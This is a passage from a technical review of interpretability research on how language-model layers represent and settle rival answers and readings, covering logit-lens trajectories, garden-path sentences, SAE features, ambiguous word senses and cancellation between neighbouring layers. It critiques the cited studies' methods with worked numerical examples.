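In the first, Chicago is about 20 times as probable as Springfield after layer 2, and Springfield ends up about seven times as probable as Chicago. In the second, Chicago leads throughout and the network answers "Chicago", yet the change of mind is still 2. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that the answer flipped. (The formula for time to decision in the second version of the paper prints "max" where the verbal definition needs the first such layer. The last layer always meets the condition, so the printed formula would put every decision there.)

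Change of mind also depends on the single lowest layer, which makes it sensitive to noise and to the number of layers. If the log-odds varied independently around zero from layer to layer, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest of GPT-2's 12 values would average about −0.8 and the lowest of Llama-3.1 405B's 126 values about −1.3. This problem mostly affects comparisons between models rather than between items within one model.

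### Which models switch

Both measures were generally higher for items with a competitor. The exceptions were the change-of-mind scores for gender bias and syllogisms.

The models also reached their answers in different ways. OLMo-2 13B first favored the competitor, then switched to the correct answer. GPT-2 favored the competitor throughout, while Llama-3.1 405B, the largest model in the study, favored the correct answer throughout. A transformer therefore doesn't have to make an early error and correct it to reach the right answer.

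The gender-bias exception may occur because the cue itself favors the correct answer. In "The soldier is somebody's grandmother", the word "grandmother" is already associated with "woman", so even a network that only followed word associations would be unlikely to start with a strong lead for "man". In the capital question, the closest association favors the wrong answer. On syllogisms, the three Llama-2 models in the first version performed at about chance, so there may have been no correct answer for them to switch to.

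In the first version, Hu and colleagues also applied the lens to each layer's contribution alone, which gives a logit for each answer. The boosting score adds the difference between the two logits to the difference between their absolute values, then divides by √2. If a layer adds 3 to Springfield and 1 to Chicago, both differences are 2 and the score is 2.8. A layer that adds nothing to Springfield and −2 to Chicago helps Springfield just as much, but its score is 0 because it works by pushing Chicago down.

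They report observing no layers of this second kind. In their data, the correct answer overtook the competitor by rising, and the competitor did not have to fall. If that is right, the switch involved no suppression, as defined earlier, at the level of whole layers. Individual heads might still have suppressed Chicago inside a layer that boosted Springfield more.

However, the score depends on an arbitrary zero point, because softmax gives the same probabilities if every logit goes up by the same amount. A layer that adds 3 to Chicago's logit and 5 to every other token's, including Springfield's, has the same effect on the output as one that subtracts 2 from Chicago's and leaves the rest unchanged. Yet the first would count as boosting Chicago and the second as suppressing it. The absence of suppressing layers could therefore be partly due to where the logits are centred.

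### Predicting human difficulty

Hu and colleagues first predicted human behaviour from the model's final layer alone, using the entropy of the output (how spread out its probabilities are), the rank and probability of the correct answer, and that answer's lead over the competitor. They then added one measure taken across the layers, such as the correct answer's average standing or the layer where its lead grew most, and tested whether the prediction improved.

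It often did. For Llama-2 7B, these were some of the largest improvements in the first version.

| Human behaviour | Added measure | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Recall accuracy | Rank of the correct answer, summed over layers | 43.5 |
| Recall, number of backspaces | Layer that boosts the correct answer most | 21.5 |
| Recognition accuracy | Layer where the correct answer's lead grows most | 25.3 |
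| Recognition response time | Layer that boosts the correct answer most | 13.0 |
| Syllogism accuracy | Log probability of the correct answer, summed over layers | 14.7 |

All five remained significant after correction for the 1,010 tests in the paper. Hu and colleagues had also expected measures that compare the two answers to matter more in recognition, where people see both cities, and the results matched. This makes it less likely that the researchers chose a favourable result after seeing the data.

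The test statistics measure the strength of the evidence, though, and give little indication of how much of the variation in human behaviour the added measures explain. They may also overstate the evidence. The recall experiment produced more than 2,000 responses to 42 questions, but each model measure takes only one value per question. The regression for recall allows for differences between people but not for other differences between questions, so anything that makes one state's capital hard for everyone could be mistaken for an effect of the model measure. In the animal study, the final-layer measures and their interactions can use up to 16 coefficients to fit 19 animals, which leaves very little variation for another measure to explain.

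The second version tested more models and compared the layer measures with a readout from the middle of the network. For models with a published tuned lens, the tuned and logit lenses predicted human data about equally well. This doesn't show whether the competitor effect would still appear with a different lens. Larger models did not always resemble people more closely.

The image results are the best reason not to treat these predictions as evidence of rivalry between answers. For the larger classifier, entropy summed over layers significantly improved the prediction of human accuracy in 94% of comparisons and of response time in 71%, even though the images had no specific wrong answer set up to compete with the right one. Blurring an image could make its category emerge late in the network and also slow people down. The layer measures may reflect difficulty in general, and Hu and colleagues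 describe their results as predicting human behavior but not yet explaining it.

Brain recordings give mixed evidence about how closely layers correspond to stages of human processing. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* compared 17 language models with the brains of people listening to 10 hours of an audiobook. Early layers best matched early brain responses, and deeper layers matched later ones. The same held for recurrent networks, which update a state from word to word. *Exploring Similarity between Neural and LLM Trajectories in Language Processing* (2025) compared 16 models with electrical recordings from the scalp. It contrasts the brain's continuous adjustment during reading with late bursts of processing in the models. Layers could follow the same order as brain responses without the model ever comparing two answers.

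*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) uses "trajectory" to mean the path of activations from one word to the next, rather than from layer to layer, and relates that path to reading times.

### Two stages, or association before context

In the first version, Hu and colleagues describe the Llama-2 results as consistent with a sort of two-stage reasoning. They compare this to psychological theories in which a quick, intuitive answer comes first and slower reasoning can override it. On this reading, Chicago is the network's initial answer, which it later corrects.

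A simpler explanation is that different information becomes available at different depths. "Illinois" is strongly associated with Chicago, and an early layer could add that association before later layers combine "Illinois" with "capital". The following invented logits reproduce the first trajectory above.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springfield | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Chicago | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
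| Log-odds | −0.5 | −3 | −1 | +2 |

Chicago rises early and stays level, and Springfield rises later. The change of mind is 3, even though neither candidate has affected the other. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by removing the representation of Chicago after layer 2. If Springfield still reached 7, its rise would not depend on a conflict with Chicago. If it rose by less or more, the later layers would be responding to Chicago in some way.

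Word frequency could produce a similar curve. Chicago is probably the more common word in the training text, and lenses can favour common or rare tokens at particular depths regardless of the question. Hu and colleagues plotted each answer's standing after the words "The capital" alone, but in the first version of the paper they excluded these control values from the analyses.

*Wrong Before Right* (2026) has a better control for this. It uses 278 pairs of contexts that differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the correct answer, such as a negation. At each layer, the study subtracts one answer's logit from the other's to get a margin, then subtracts the second context's margin from the first's. Suppose the lens adds 2 to the margin for "yes" over "no" in both contexts, and the contexts themselves contribute +1 and −1. The margins are then 3 and 1, and their difference is 2, which reflects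 only the contexts because the lens's bias cancels out.

The study still finds a wrong preference at middle depth, followed by what it calls a late rescue. Frequency alone can't explain this, and neither can associations that the two contexts share. A layer that ignored the negation would give a difference of 0, whereas these layers seem to respond to it in the wrong direction. The negating word might have misleading associations of its own, or the middle layers might represent the negation correctly but in a form that the unembedding decodes with the wrong sign. The curves can't distinguish these possibilities from a real early error that later layers correct.

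*The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) suggests that an early lead may not matter much to the output. The study followed four language models answering short factual questions. For the first half to two thirds of each network, the activations held only a weak trace of the answer, and moving them almost never changed the reply to the right one. The answer then appeared at one layer. From that layer on, activations for questions with the same answer clustered together, and moving an activation to another cluster changed the reply. In near misses, the right answer came second at that layer. The questions were not chosen to have a tempting wrong answer, so an early lead for Chicago could still influence the output. But a readout that favours Chicago in the first half of a network doesn't necessarily mean that the network is ready to answer "Chicago".

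A wrong start does not always lead to a correction. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined clips that a model identified correctly from the sound but wrongly from its own written caption, which had left out the decisive detail. About 85% of the wrong answers formed before the output layer, typically at about the depth where correct answers first appear, and the model then kept them. The sample contains only answers that ended up wrong, so it could not have shown many successful corrections. Still, the simpler account predicts this result when the model never receives the missing information.

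### When context arrives too late

The best support for that account comes from interventions on a different kind of mistake. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) gave a model a cue such as "I am holding a fishing rod", followed by "I see a bank", then asked whether the bank was a geographical feature or a financial institution. They also tested professions and gender, and prompts that contradict a stored fact. Adding as many as five irrelevant sentences made the answers much worse.

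They propose that these mistakes come from a race between two processes that run through the same layers. In one, the position of "bank" gathers information from "fishing rod". In the other, the words of the question gather information from "bank". If the second happens before "fishing rod" has changed the representation of "bank", the question picks up the wrong sense, and later improvements at "bank" come too late. The river reading may never have reached the position where the model answers, even though the final answer looks as if the model considered the river bank and rejected it.

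Their main tests used the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2, which has 42 layers. They counted an item as correct only if the model answered "yes" to the right question and "no" to its opposite, so guessing would score 25%. Blocking attention to the cue in groups of five layers lowered accuracy when those layers were early. Blocking attention to the irrelevant sentences in early layers raised accuracy. From about halfway up the network, blocking either made little difference.

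They then took the representation of "bank" from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier one in the same prompt. Accuracy rose on all three sets of questions. For ambiguous words, it rose by more than 30 percentage points, from 50%. The inserted vector passes through the layers between those two points again, so the gain might have come from extra processing. To check this, they held the vector fixed from the insertion point up to the layer it came from, and the results were similar. The network did form a better representation of "bank", but too late to use it in answering the question.

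Lepori and colleagues got the 30-point gain by searching over pairs of layers for each question and counting a success if any pair worked. No single pair came close to that gain, and inserting late representations into the very first layers often did harm. Random noise with its own search over layers helped only slightly, so the search can't account for most of the effect. The blocking and insertion results also held in Llama-2 13B and a smaller Gemma model.

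They also copied the vector for an ambiguous word into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe it. When the context implied a water source, the vector for "spring" produced a description of a Java programming framework at layer 0, the season at layer 6 and the water source at layer 8. A vector that carries little context could easily produce the word's most common meanings by default, so this sequence doesn't establish that one meaning replaced another. The descriptions also don't show that the network compared the season with the water source.

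In Lepori and colleagues' logit-lens results, "no" ranked above "yes" in the first half of the layers and below it for much of the second, whatever the question and even when the model went on to answer "no". A question whose correct answer was "yes" would therefore get a positive change-of-mind score even without a tempting wrong answer. They avoided this by comparing questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, separately for each correct answer. The two groups diverged only around layer 20.

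Blocking attention to the cue also stopped mattering at roughly that point. If the Llama-2 models handle the capital question in a similar way, the final position may already have the information it needs to produce Springfield while Chicago still leads in the lens. The late switch would then turn this information into a city name. Researchers could test this by blocking attention to "Illinois" and "capital" just before the log-odds change sign and seeing whether Springfield still wins.

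## Experiments with ambiguous words and sentences

Both readings of an ambiguous sentence fit the words so far, so if transformers ever represent rival interpretations, they should do so here. Researchers can look for a separate trace of each reading. By contrast, "Chicago" was never a correct answer to the question about Illinois, so a model that favours it for a few layers may just be wrong in those layers.

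Much of this research uses garden-path sentences, which at first seem to have one structure but turn out to have another. In "After the politician signed the bill was sent to the archive", people tend to take "the bill" as the object of "signed" and then slow down at "was", where that reading fails.

### One reading or several

Psychologists have long disagreed about what readers do with such sentences. In serial theories, a reader builds one structure at a time, so someone who has just reached "bill" has only the object reading in mind. In parallel theories, the reader keeps several structures and weights each one. Theories also differ about what happens at "was". In some, the reader repairs the existing structure, for example by detaching "the bill" from "signed". In others, the reader reanalyzes the sentence by going back to the words and building a new structure.

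Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, write the parallel view as a weighted average:

P(next word) = sum over structures of P(next word | structure) × P(structure).

Suppose that after "bill" the object reading has a weight of 0.8 and the new-subject reading 0.2, and that "was" has a probability of 0.001 under the object reading and 0.3 under the new-subject reading. The overall probability of "was" is then 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.061. The new-subject reading contributes 0.060 of this, so its weight rises from 0.2 to about 0.99 when "was" arrives.

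This settles the ambiguity without either reading acting on the other. Each reading gained or lost weight according to how well it predicted the word, and the weights had to sum to one. Normalisation explains the whole effect, so it isn't competition as defined earlier. A network could therefore carry several readings and end up with one of them without comparing them.

Researchers often relate reading times to a word's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. In the example, "was" has a surprisal of about 4 bits. A serial reader considering only the object reading would give "was" a probability of 0.001, for a surprisal of about 10 bits, so readers who consider fewer structures should slow down more. Timkey and colleagues tested this with recurrent neural network grammars, which predict words and sentence structure together and let researchers set how many structures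 to keep. They tried 12 settings between 1 and 1,000 and compared the predicted delays with reading times from 2,000 people.

Keeping fewer structures lengthened the predicted delays, but they were still much shorter than people's actual delays. In sentences like "The girl fed the lamb was upset", people take over 300 milliseconds longer to read the three words starting at "was" than when the sentence begins "The girl who was fed". GPT-2's surprisal is about 4 bits higher on those words, and each bit normally adds about 2 milliseconds of reading time, so the predicted delay is only about 8 milliseconds.

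Even after Timkey and colleagues removed every structure compatible with the correct reading, the predicted delays were far too short. The researchers suggest that people do something extra, such as reanalysis. So the much weaker garden-path effects in language models aren't good evidence that the models keep more readings open than people do. Finding out how many readings the models keep open requires looking at their activations.

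### Features for two readings of one sentence

Hanna and Mueller did this with Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. They began with 72 sentences, 24 of each of three types. The politician's sentence belongs to the first type. The second includes "The guitarist knew the song", which can end there or continue with "was too long". The third includes "The woman brought the mail", which can also begin a sentence about a woman to whom someone brought the mail. Hanna and Mueller excluded the third type from their main analyses because the models gave low probability to both of the tokens they were tracking. That left 24 bill sentences and 24 song sentences.

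They first checked that the models respond to grammar. Replacing "signed" with "rejected" made the comma more likely and "was" less likely, and replacing it with "arrived" had the opposite effect. But even after "arrived", Pythia-70m gave the comma about as much probability as "was". On the ambiguous versions, it gave the comma a higher probability than "was" in bill sentences and a lower one in song sentences.

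They then looked for the SAE features behind these preferences. Let m be the probability of the comma minus that of "was" (in song sentences, a full stop takes the place of the comma). To estimate each feature's effect on m from gradients, they used attribution patching:

estimated effect = a × ∂m/∂a.

Here a is the feature's activation and ∂m/∂a is how fast m changes as a changes. Multiplying the two gives the total change in m between 0 and a if that rate is constant.

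The slope often isn't constant. Suppose m rises by 0.5 as a feature's activation goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, and the activation is 2. Removing the feature would lower m by 0.5, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero too. Hanna and Mueller therefore averaged the slope over ten steps between 0 and a. In this example, about half of the points fall on the rising part, where the slope is 0.5, so the average slope is about 0.25. The estimated effect is then about 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which is correct.

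(With this formula, a feature that favours the comma gets a positive score, but the paper labels such features negative. The mismatch doesn't affect which features they selected, because they went by the size of the score.)

They kept every feature with an estimated effect larger than 0.1 in either direction, which gave 65 features for bill sentences and 155 for song sentences. They labelled each feature by hand, using the text that activates it most strongly. Most were word detectors in the earliest layers. One activates only on "the", and it shifted the model's preference even though "the" fits both readings equally well. In the upper layers, they found features for subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses. The end-of-clause features are especially useful for telling the readings apart, because the first clause ends at "bill" in the object reading and at "signed" in the new-subject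 reading.

To test the labels, the researchers clamped features, which means holding them at chosen values while the model runs. In the bill sentences, they set the subject detectors to 2 and the object detectors to 0 at "bill". They set the end-of-clause detectors to 2 at "signed" and 0 at "bill". Together, these changes made "was" more probable than the comma. In the song sentences, turning the subject detectors off and the object detectors up made the full stop more probable than "was". Clamping the same number of random features had no effect. The results also held on a larger set of nearly 16,000 sentences.

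The reversal was less convincing for Gemma on song sentences. The probability of the full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, while the probability of "was" fell to 0.000000001. The full stop overtook "was", but other tokens had more than 99% of the probability, so it's unclear which reading, if either, the model reached.

Hanna and Mueller then tested whether features for both readings are active at once. They ran Pythia-70m on the ambiguous fragments and recorded the activations of the labelled features in its upper layers. In both types of sentence, the features for each reading had a mean activation between 0.27 and 0.41, and on average more than half of them were active.

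At least some sentences must activate features for both readings. If each sentence activated features for only one reading, the two average percentages of active features would add up to at most 100, but both are above 50.

### Whether the two readings compete

These results make it likely that Pythia-70m represents both readings, but they don't show that the readings compete. Hanna and Mueller set the subject and object features by hand in the same run, so they couldn't see how either group affects the other. A better test would set only the object features in one layer and record the subject features in the next. Hanna and Mueller also estimated links between features, but they say they haven't verified what the links do, including whether one feature enables or blocks another.

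They measured joint activity only on ambiguous fragments, which is another gap. "Rejected" rules out the new-subject reading. If the features for that reading were just as active after "rejected", their activity would not mean that the model still treats the reading as possible.

A related measurement suggests that this concern is real. Hanna and Mueller trained a structural probe, a small network that takes the activations of two words at one layer and outputs probabilities for the grammatical relation between them. On the ambiguous fragments, the probe gave moderate probability to both readings at every layer except the last, where it performs poorly anyway. But in most of the unambiguous sentences, it also gave some probability to the reading that the sentence ruled out. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) raises a broader doubt about such probes, because it found that what they recover from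 a model doesn't explain the model's performance on grammatical tests.

The selected features also account poorly for the models' preferences. Hanna and Mueller ran each model with only these features, plus everything in the earliest layers, and measured the gap between the two tokens' logits. From both this gap and the full model's gap, they subtracted the gap that remains with every feature removed, then divided the first result by the second. This ratio, called faithfulness, should be close to 1.

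| Model | Song sentences | Bill sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.20 | 3.48 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.07 | 0.23 |

For song sentences, Pythia's selected features reproduce only a fifth of the gap. For bill sentences, they produce a gap more than three times too large, probably because the selection misses many features that favour the comma. Closely matching the full gap takes many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, which is too many to label by hand. If either model has a mechanism that compares the two readings, the selection could easily have missed it.

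Hanna and Mueller conclude that the models represent both readings, but say it remains unclear whether the models have any mechanism that detects the conflict between them or selects one. Their main experiments could not have shown the models resolving the ambiguity across layers, because the fragments contain nothing that should make a model drop either reading.

### Repair, reanalysis or neither

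Hanna and Mueller also studied what happens after a word rules out one reading of a sentence. They say that a model repairs its interpretation if, from that word onwards, it relies on the subject and object features it computed earlier. It reanalyses the sentence if it relies only on neutral features, such as word detectors, from which it may build new grammatical features. Repair and reanalysis are both changes along the sequence, not between layers.

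They tested this with comprehension questions. After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", people often say that the boy fed the chicken, although the sentence means that someone fed the chicken to him. Pythia-70m scored 50% on such questions, no better than chance. Gemma scored 83.3% on song sentences and 70.9% on bill sentences, so they used Gemma for the rest of the analysis.

They used attribution patching again to find the features that affect Gemma's preference for "Yes" over "No". They measured the overlap with the earlier list by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0% for song sentences and 0.2% for bill sentences. The most influential features had little to do with grammar, and many simply made "Yes" or "No" more likely. Some of the features that made "Yes" more likely respond to phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course".

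Removing the earlier features rarely changed the answers much. The two largest changes were on bill sentences, where accuracy rose to 79.2% in one test and fell to 60.4% in another. With 48 questions, these are changes of only four and five answers. Both came from removing features that Hanna and Mueller had found using a sentence type they dropped from the main analysis, so neither suggests that Gemma was reusing its reading of the bill sentence.

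They conclude that Gemma neither repairs nor reanalyses, since it doesn't reuse the old grammatical features or appear to build new ones. But the tiny overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because one list concerns the choice between punctuation and "was" and the other the choice between "Yes" and "No", so the features that act directly on the output would differ anyway. The earlier list is also very incomplete, as Gemma's faithfulness scores show. The questions come after the whole sentence, so Gemma could have already used its subject and object features at "smiled" and passed on only the result. To test this, researchers could run the sentence up to "smiled", block attention from that position to "chicken", and see whether the later answers change.

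### When feature codes change

When one set of SAE features switches off and another switches on, the model may not have changed its interpretation. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priors in Time* that a standard SAE encodes each token's activation separately, although neighbouring activations have a lot in common. An SAE that can use only a few features for each activation may give two very similar activations quite different codes.

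Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a predictable part, which it builds from earlier tokens using attention, and a novel part, which is the remainder and is encoded with an ordinary SAE. They trained both methods on activations from a layer about halfway through Gemma-2-2b.

The researchers tested the methods on 50 garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boat", in which "the old" is the subject and "man" is the verb. Each had an unambiguous partner, such as "The sailors man the boat". They averaged the codes within the subject, the verb and the object, and measured how similar these averages were. The similarities differed sharply between the garden-path sentences and their partners when computed from standard SAE codes, but hardly differed when computed from the predictable part. In the paper's examples, clustering the SAE codes grouped the words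 according to the misleading structure, while the predictable part matched the correct one.

Both results come from the same activations, so a sharp change in SAE features doesn't necessarily mean that everything the model represents about the sentence has changed. If a feature for one reading of "man" is active in "The old man" but inactive in "The sailors man", the difference could come partly from how the SAE divides up the activation.

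The stable part may not be the model's true interpretation, though. Some of its stability comes from the method, which builds it from context so that it changes slowly. In tests on other text, it made up about three quarters or more of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11 to 17% of the variance, compared with 64 to 66% for the novel part. A component unaffected by the ambiguity could also give similar results for both kinds of sentence. The SAE codes could have changed simply because "old" and "sailors" are different words.

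The claim that the predictable part finds the correct structure also needs qualifying. At "man", the model hasn't yet seen "the boat", so the activation there can't contain a correction based on those words, though it could keep both structures open, as Lubana and colleagues suggest. They didn't intervene on either part in the garden-path sentences, so we don't know which one the model's predictions depend on. They also compared sentences at a single layer, which doesn't show a reading changing from one layer to the next.

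### Word senses that separate and draw closer again

Ambiguous words allow a more direct comparison across layers. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) studied GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They used two types of words: homonyms such as "bank", and words such as "mouse" that have gained a newer, related meaning. Depending on the model, 156 to 167 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 pairs of the second type passed their checks for the main comparison.

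At each layer, the researchers measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between the activations of the same word in two sentences that call for different senses. They also used the logit lens to compare the next-token predictions. In a separate patching experiment, they copied the activation from one sentence into the other and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens then matched those of the source sentence.

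The table gives the results for homonyms. The distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models, and the overlap is for patching in one direction.

| Model | Distance: early, middle, late layers | Overlap after patching: early, middle, late |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 0.34, 0.79, 0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.28, 0.73, 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 0.23, 0.66, 0.95 |

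In all three models, the activations were furthest apart in the middle layers and closer together in the late ones, although in Qwen the distance rose again at the final layer. But the predictions kept moving apart. In GPT-2, the KL divergence between them averaged 2.1 in the early layers, 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late layers.

A small example shows how both things can happen at once. Let s, d and u be orthogonal directions. The two sentences share s. In the unembedding, d has no effect on the logits, and u raises the logit for "money" relative to "fish".

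| Stage | Activation in the money sentence | Activation in the river sentence | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 3s + 2d | 3s − 2d | 0.62 |
| Late layer | 3s + u | 3s − u | 0.20 |

The activations are now much closer together, but the small remaining difference is in a direction that affects the output. At the middle layer, the difference has no effect on the unembedding's result, so the logit lens gives the same prediction for both. At the late layer, u makes up about 0.32 of the first vector's length and −0.32 of the second's. If the unembedding multiplies this share by 10 to get the log-odds, the odds are about 24 to 1 for "money" in one sentence and about 24 to 1 for "fish" in the other.

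A loss of separation between the two senses therefore doesn't show that the model has resolved the ambiguity. In the late layers of these models, the senses are harder to tell apart by distance, even though this is where they affect the predictions most. The model may have moved the distinction into a form that the output step can use, rather than dropping one sense or merging the two.

The distance also compares two separate runs of the model, one for each sentence, so it can't show whether two senses compete within one run. The curve could look the same whether the river sense of "bank" was present in the money sentence and then lost, or was never a serious candidate.

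The patching result adds less than Scott and colleagues suggest. A swap in the last few layers could have such a large effect only if they made it at the position where the model makes its prediction, because almost no layers remain to carry information there from another position. Replacing the activation there after the very last layer would carry over the source sentence's prediction whatever the activation contained, so an overlap close to 1 in the late layers is nearly automatic. The overlaps of 0.66 to 0.79 in the middle layers are more interesting, because many layers still run after the swap. They suggest that much of the context's influence on the next token has already reached that position by the middle layers.

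Some of the sentence pairs are also a problem. "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are identical through the word "pen", so a model that processes text from left to right must have the same activation at "pen" in both. Yet the paper lists this pair as passing its check for different predictions in all three models, which shouldn't be possible if the predictions were taken at "pen".

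The comparison also lacks a control for ordinary differences in context. Two sentences about river banks may also give "bank" quite different activations. Scott and colleagues did compare homonyms in Llama with words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". Distances were much larger for homonyms, with a median of 0.55 in the middle layers, compared with 0.22 for the reordered sentences. But the reordered sentences contain the same words, while the homonym sentences usually contain different ones, so this doesn't separate the effect of a different sense from that of different surrounding words.

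*Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure that would help. It compares the distances between a word's uses in one subject area, such as "current" in physics, with the distances to its uses in another, such as economics. The toolkit measures this at every layer, partly because of Scott and colleagues' findings, but the manual reports no results.

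### Attention heads that pick up the cue

To choose between senses, a model has to move information from the context to the ambiguous word. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for the attention heads that do this, using phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They used 504 sentence pairs, in which the word had the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others. People had rated how closely related the word's two uses were in each pair. The cosine distance between the word's two activations accounted for 15% of the variation in these ratings in the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, and 52% in a model with 410 million.

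Because the Pythia developers had saved versions of the models throughout training, Rivière and Trott could also see when this ability appeared. In the 14-million-parameter model, the score nearly reached its final value about 1.4% of the way through training. Around the same time, two heads in layer 3 began to attend strongly from the noun to the word before it, such as "marinated".

One of these heads was largely just picking out the previous word. When Rivière and Trott wrote "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mostly to "of", while the other head still attended to "friendly". Neither head worked well when the cue was a verb instead of an adjective. The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that found the cue in all of these tests.

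They then disabled the heads by zeroing the weights that determine where they attend. On average over training, this lowered the small model's score by 0.03 more than disabling other heads in the same layer did, a large loss for a model whose score never gets far above 0.15. In the larger model, the extra loss averaged only about 0.001 across layers, and there was no extra loss at the layer with the best score. The larger model's other heads may do the same work, or the disabled heads may matter less than their attention suggests.

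Either way, the model could resolve the ambiguity without deliberation, just as "arrived" alone could resolve it in the politician's sentence. The vector that enters the network for "lamb" is the same in both phrases and probably reflects both senses, but a head could copy information from "marinated" that directly strengthens the food sense. The heads may not be specific to ambiguous words, since Rivière and Trott didn't test phrases such as "marinated pork", where the noun has only one relevant sense. If the heads behave the same way there, they probably attach adjectives to nouns in general.

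There is also direct evidence that attention can be a poor guide to what a model relies on. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) studied heads that attend from verbs to their subjects and forced them to attend to a different noun. If the models used these heads to identify the subject, they should have treated the other noun as the subject, but their predictions still fitted the real subject better.

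## Layers that partly cancel the layer before them

The experiments so far followed particular candidates, such as Chicago or the river sense of "bank", through the layers. Patrawala and colleagues instead asked whether layers counteract each other in ordinary text, regardless of meaning. They studied seven families of open models in work first presented at NeurIPS 2025 and later revised. In five of the families, layers tend to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. This happens at almost every token, whether or not the text contains anything to resolve.

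### The angle between two contributions

For each token, they compared what different layers add to the stream, using the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(c(i), c(j)) = c(i) · c(j) / (|c(i)| × |c(j)|).

Here |c| is the length of c. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for exact opposites.

Suppose layer i writes (1, 0) and layer i+1 writes (−0.2, 0.98), which has the same length. The cosine between the two vectors is −0.2, and their sum is (0.8, 0.98). The later layer has removed a fifth of what the earlier one wrote, while most of its output goes in a new direction. The amount removed also depends on length, so a vector twice as long at the same angle, (−0.4, 1.96), would remove two fifths. In both cases the reversal is modest, far less than the 91% erasure that Janiak and colleagues found in their four-layer model.

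Patrawala and colleagues averaged the cosines over about 100,000 tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2. Most pairs that showed the effect had cosines between −0.15 and −0.3, and the lowest was −0.4. The opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of each network. Layers further apart wrote mostly at right angles to each other or in somewhat similar directions. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models showed no consistent opposition between neighbours.

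These values are unlikely to arise by chance. The cosine between two random vectors with 4,096 entries is usually close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. But layers don't write in random directions. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, 500 to 800 directions account for 80% of the variation in a layer's output. As a fairer baseline, Patrawala and colleagues compared layer i's contribution at one token with layer i+1's at a different token. The standard deviation of the cosines doubled to 0.033, but their mean was still close to zero, at −0.004. Neighbouring layers therefore oppose each other only when they process the same token.

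The cosines for individual tokens and layers have two peaks, one near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1. Patrawala and colleagues count anything below −0.1 as a correction. Common tokens in Llama 3.1 8B average roughly 8 to 12 corrections across 31 pairs of neighbouring layers. This gives researchers a baseline. If a feature for the new-subject reading appears at one layer and weakens at the next, they need to know how often features do this in sentences with only one reading.

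The stream itself can change slowly while this happens. If the stream has length 10 and a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the cosine between the stream before and after is 10/√101, or about 0.995. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found in *Transformer Dynamics* that successive states of the stream in Llama 3.1 8B are similar, and more so at later layers.

Individual features can still be short-lived. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) used one SAE for all the layers of a model, so it did not need to match features between separate dictionaries. The researchers expected many features to be active at several layers because neighbouring states are similar, but on individual prompts a much larger share was active at only one. Cancellation by the next layer could explain some of these features, but so could a small change in the stream that makes the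 SAE produce a different code.

### Training and types of token

Training produces the opposition between layers. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent pattern 5% of the way through pretraining, the earliest stage they describe for that model. By 21%, negative cosines had begun to appear in the middle layers, and these later strengthened and spread. Two OLMo 2 models developed the same way. All these measurements use a single text of about 500 tokens, a tutorial on the programming library PyTorch, but the researchers say the choice of text makes little difference.

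They suspect that dropout explains why GPT-2 and Phi differ. Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero during training, which could make it hard for one layer to cancel another precisely. Training otherwise identical models with and without dropout would test this. Whatever the reason, a language model can work without neighbour correction. GPT-2 Small is also one of the models in which Scott and colleagues saw the senses of ambiguous words separate and then draw closer again, so something else must cause that pattern there.

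Patrawala and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write about 79,000 tokens in response to 100 requests for essays, memos and similar texts, to see which tokens receive the most corrections. One newline token averaged 12.4 corrections, compared with 7.6 for "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation generally ranked high, and many English nouns ranked low. The researchers suggest that corrections are more common when a token's meaning depends heavily on context.

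The results for "Jul", "Today" and "user" are weaker evidence than they appear, because these tokens almost certainly come from a fixed header that precedes every request, which would make them one context counted 100 times. "Jul" occurs 100 times, the same as the number of responses, and averages exactly 14.00 corrections with a standard error of zero. "Today" and "user" show the same pattern. The newline result doesn't have this problem, but ordinary words such as "make" and "high" also average more than 11 corrections.

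Patrawala and colleagues also found that, across 2,000 long documents, each additional 1,000 tokens of context came with about one more correction per token. This effect is small compared with the difference of nearly five corrections between the newline and "sustainability".

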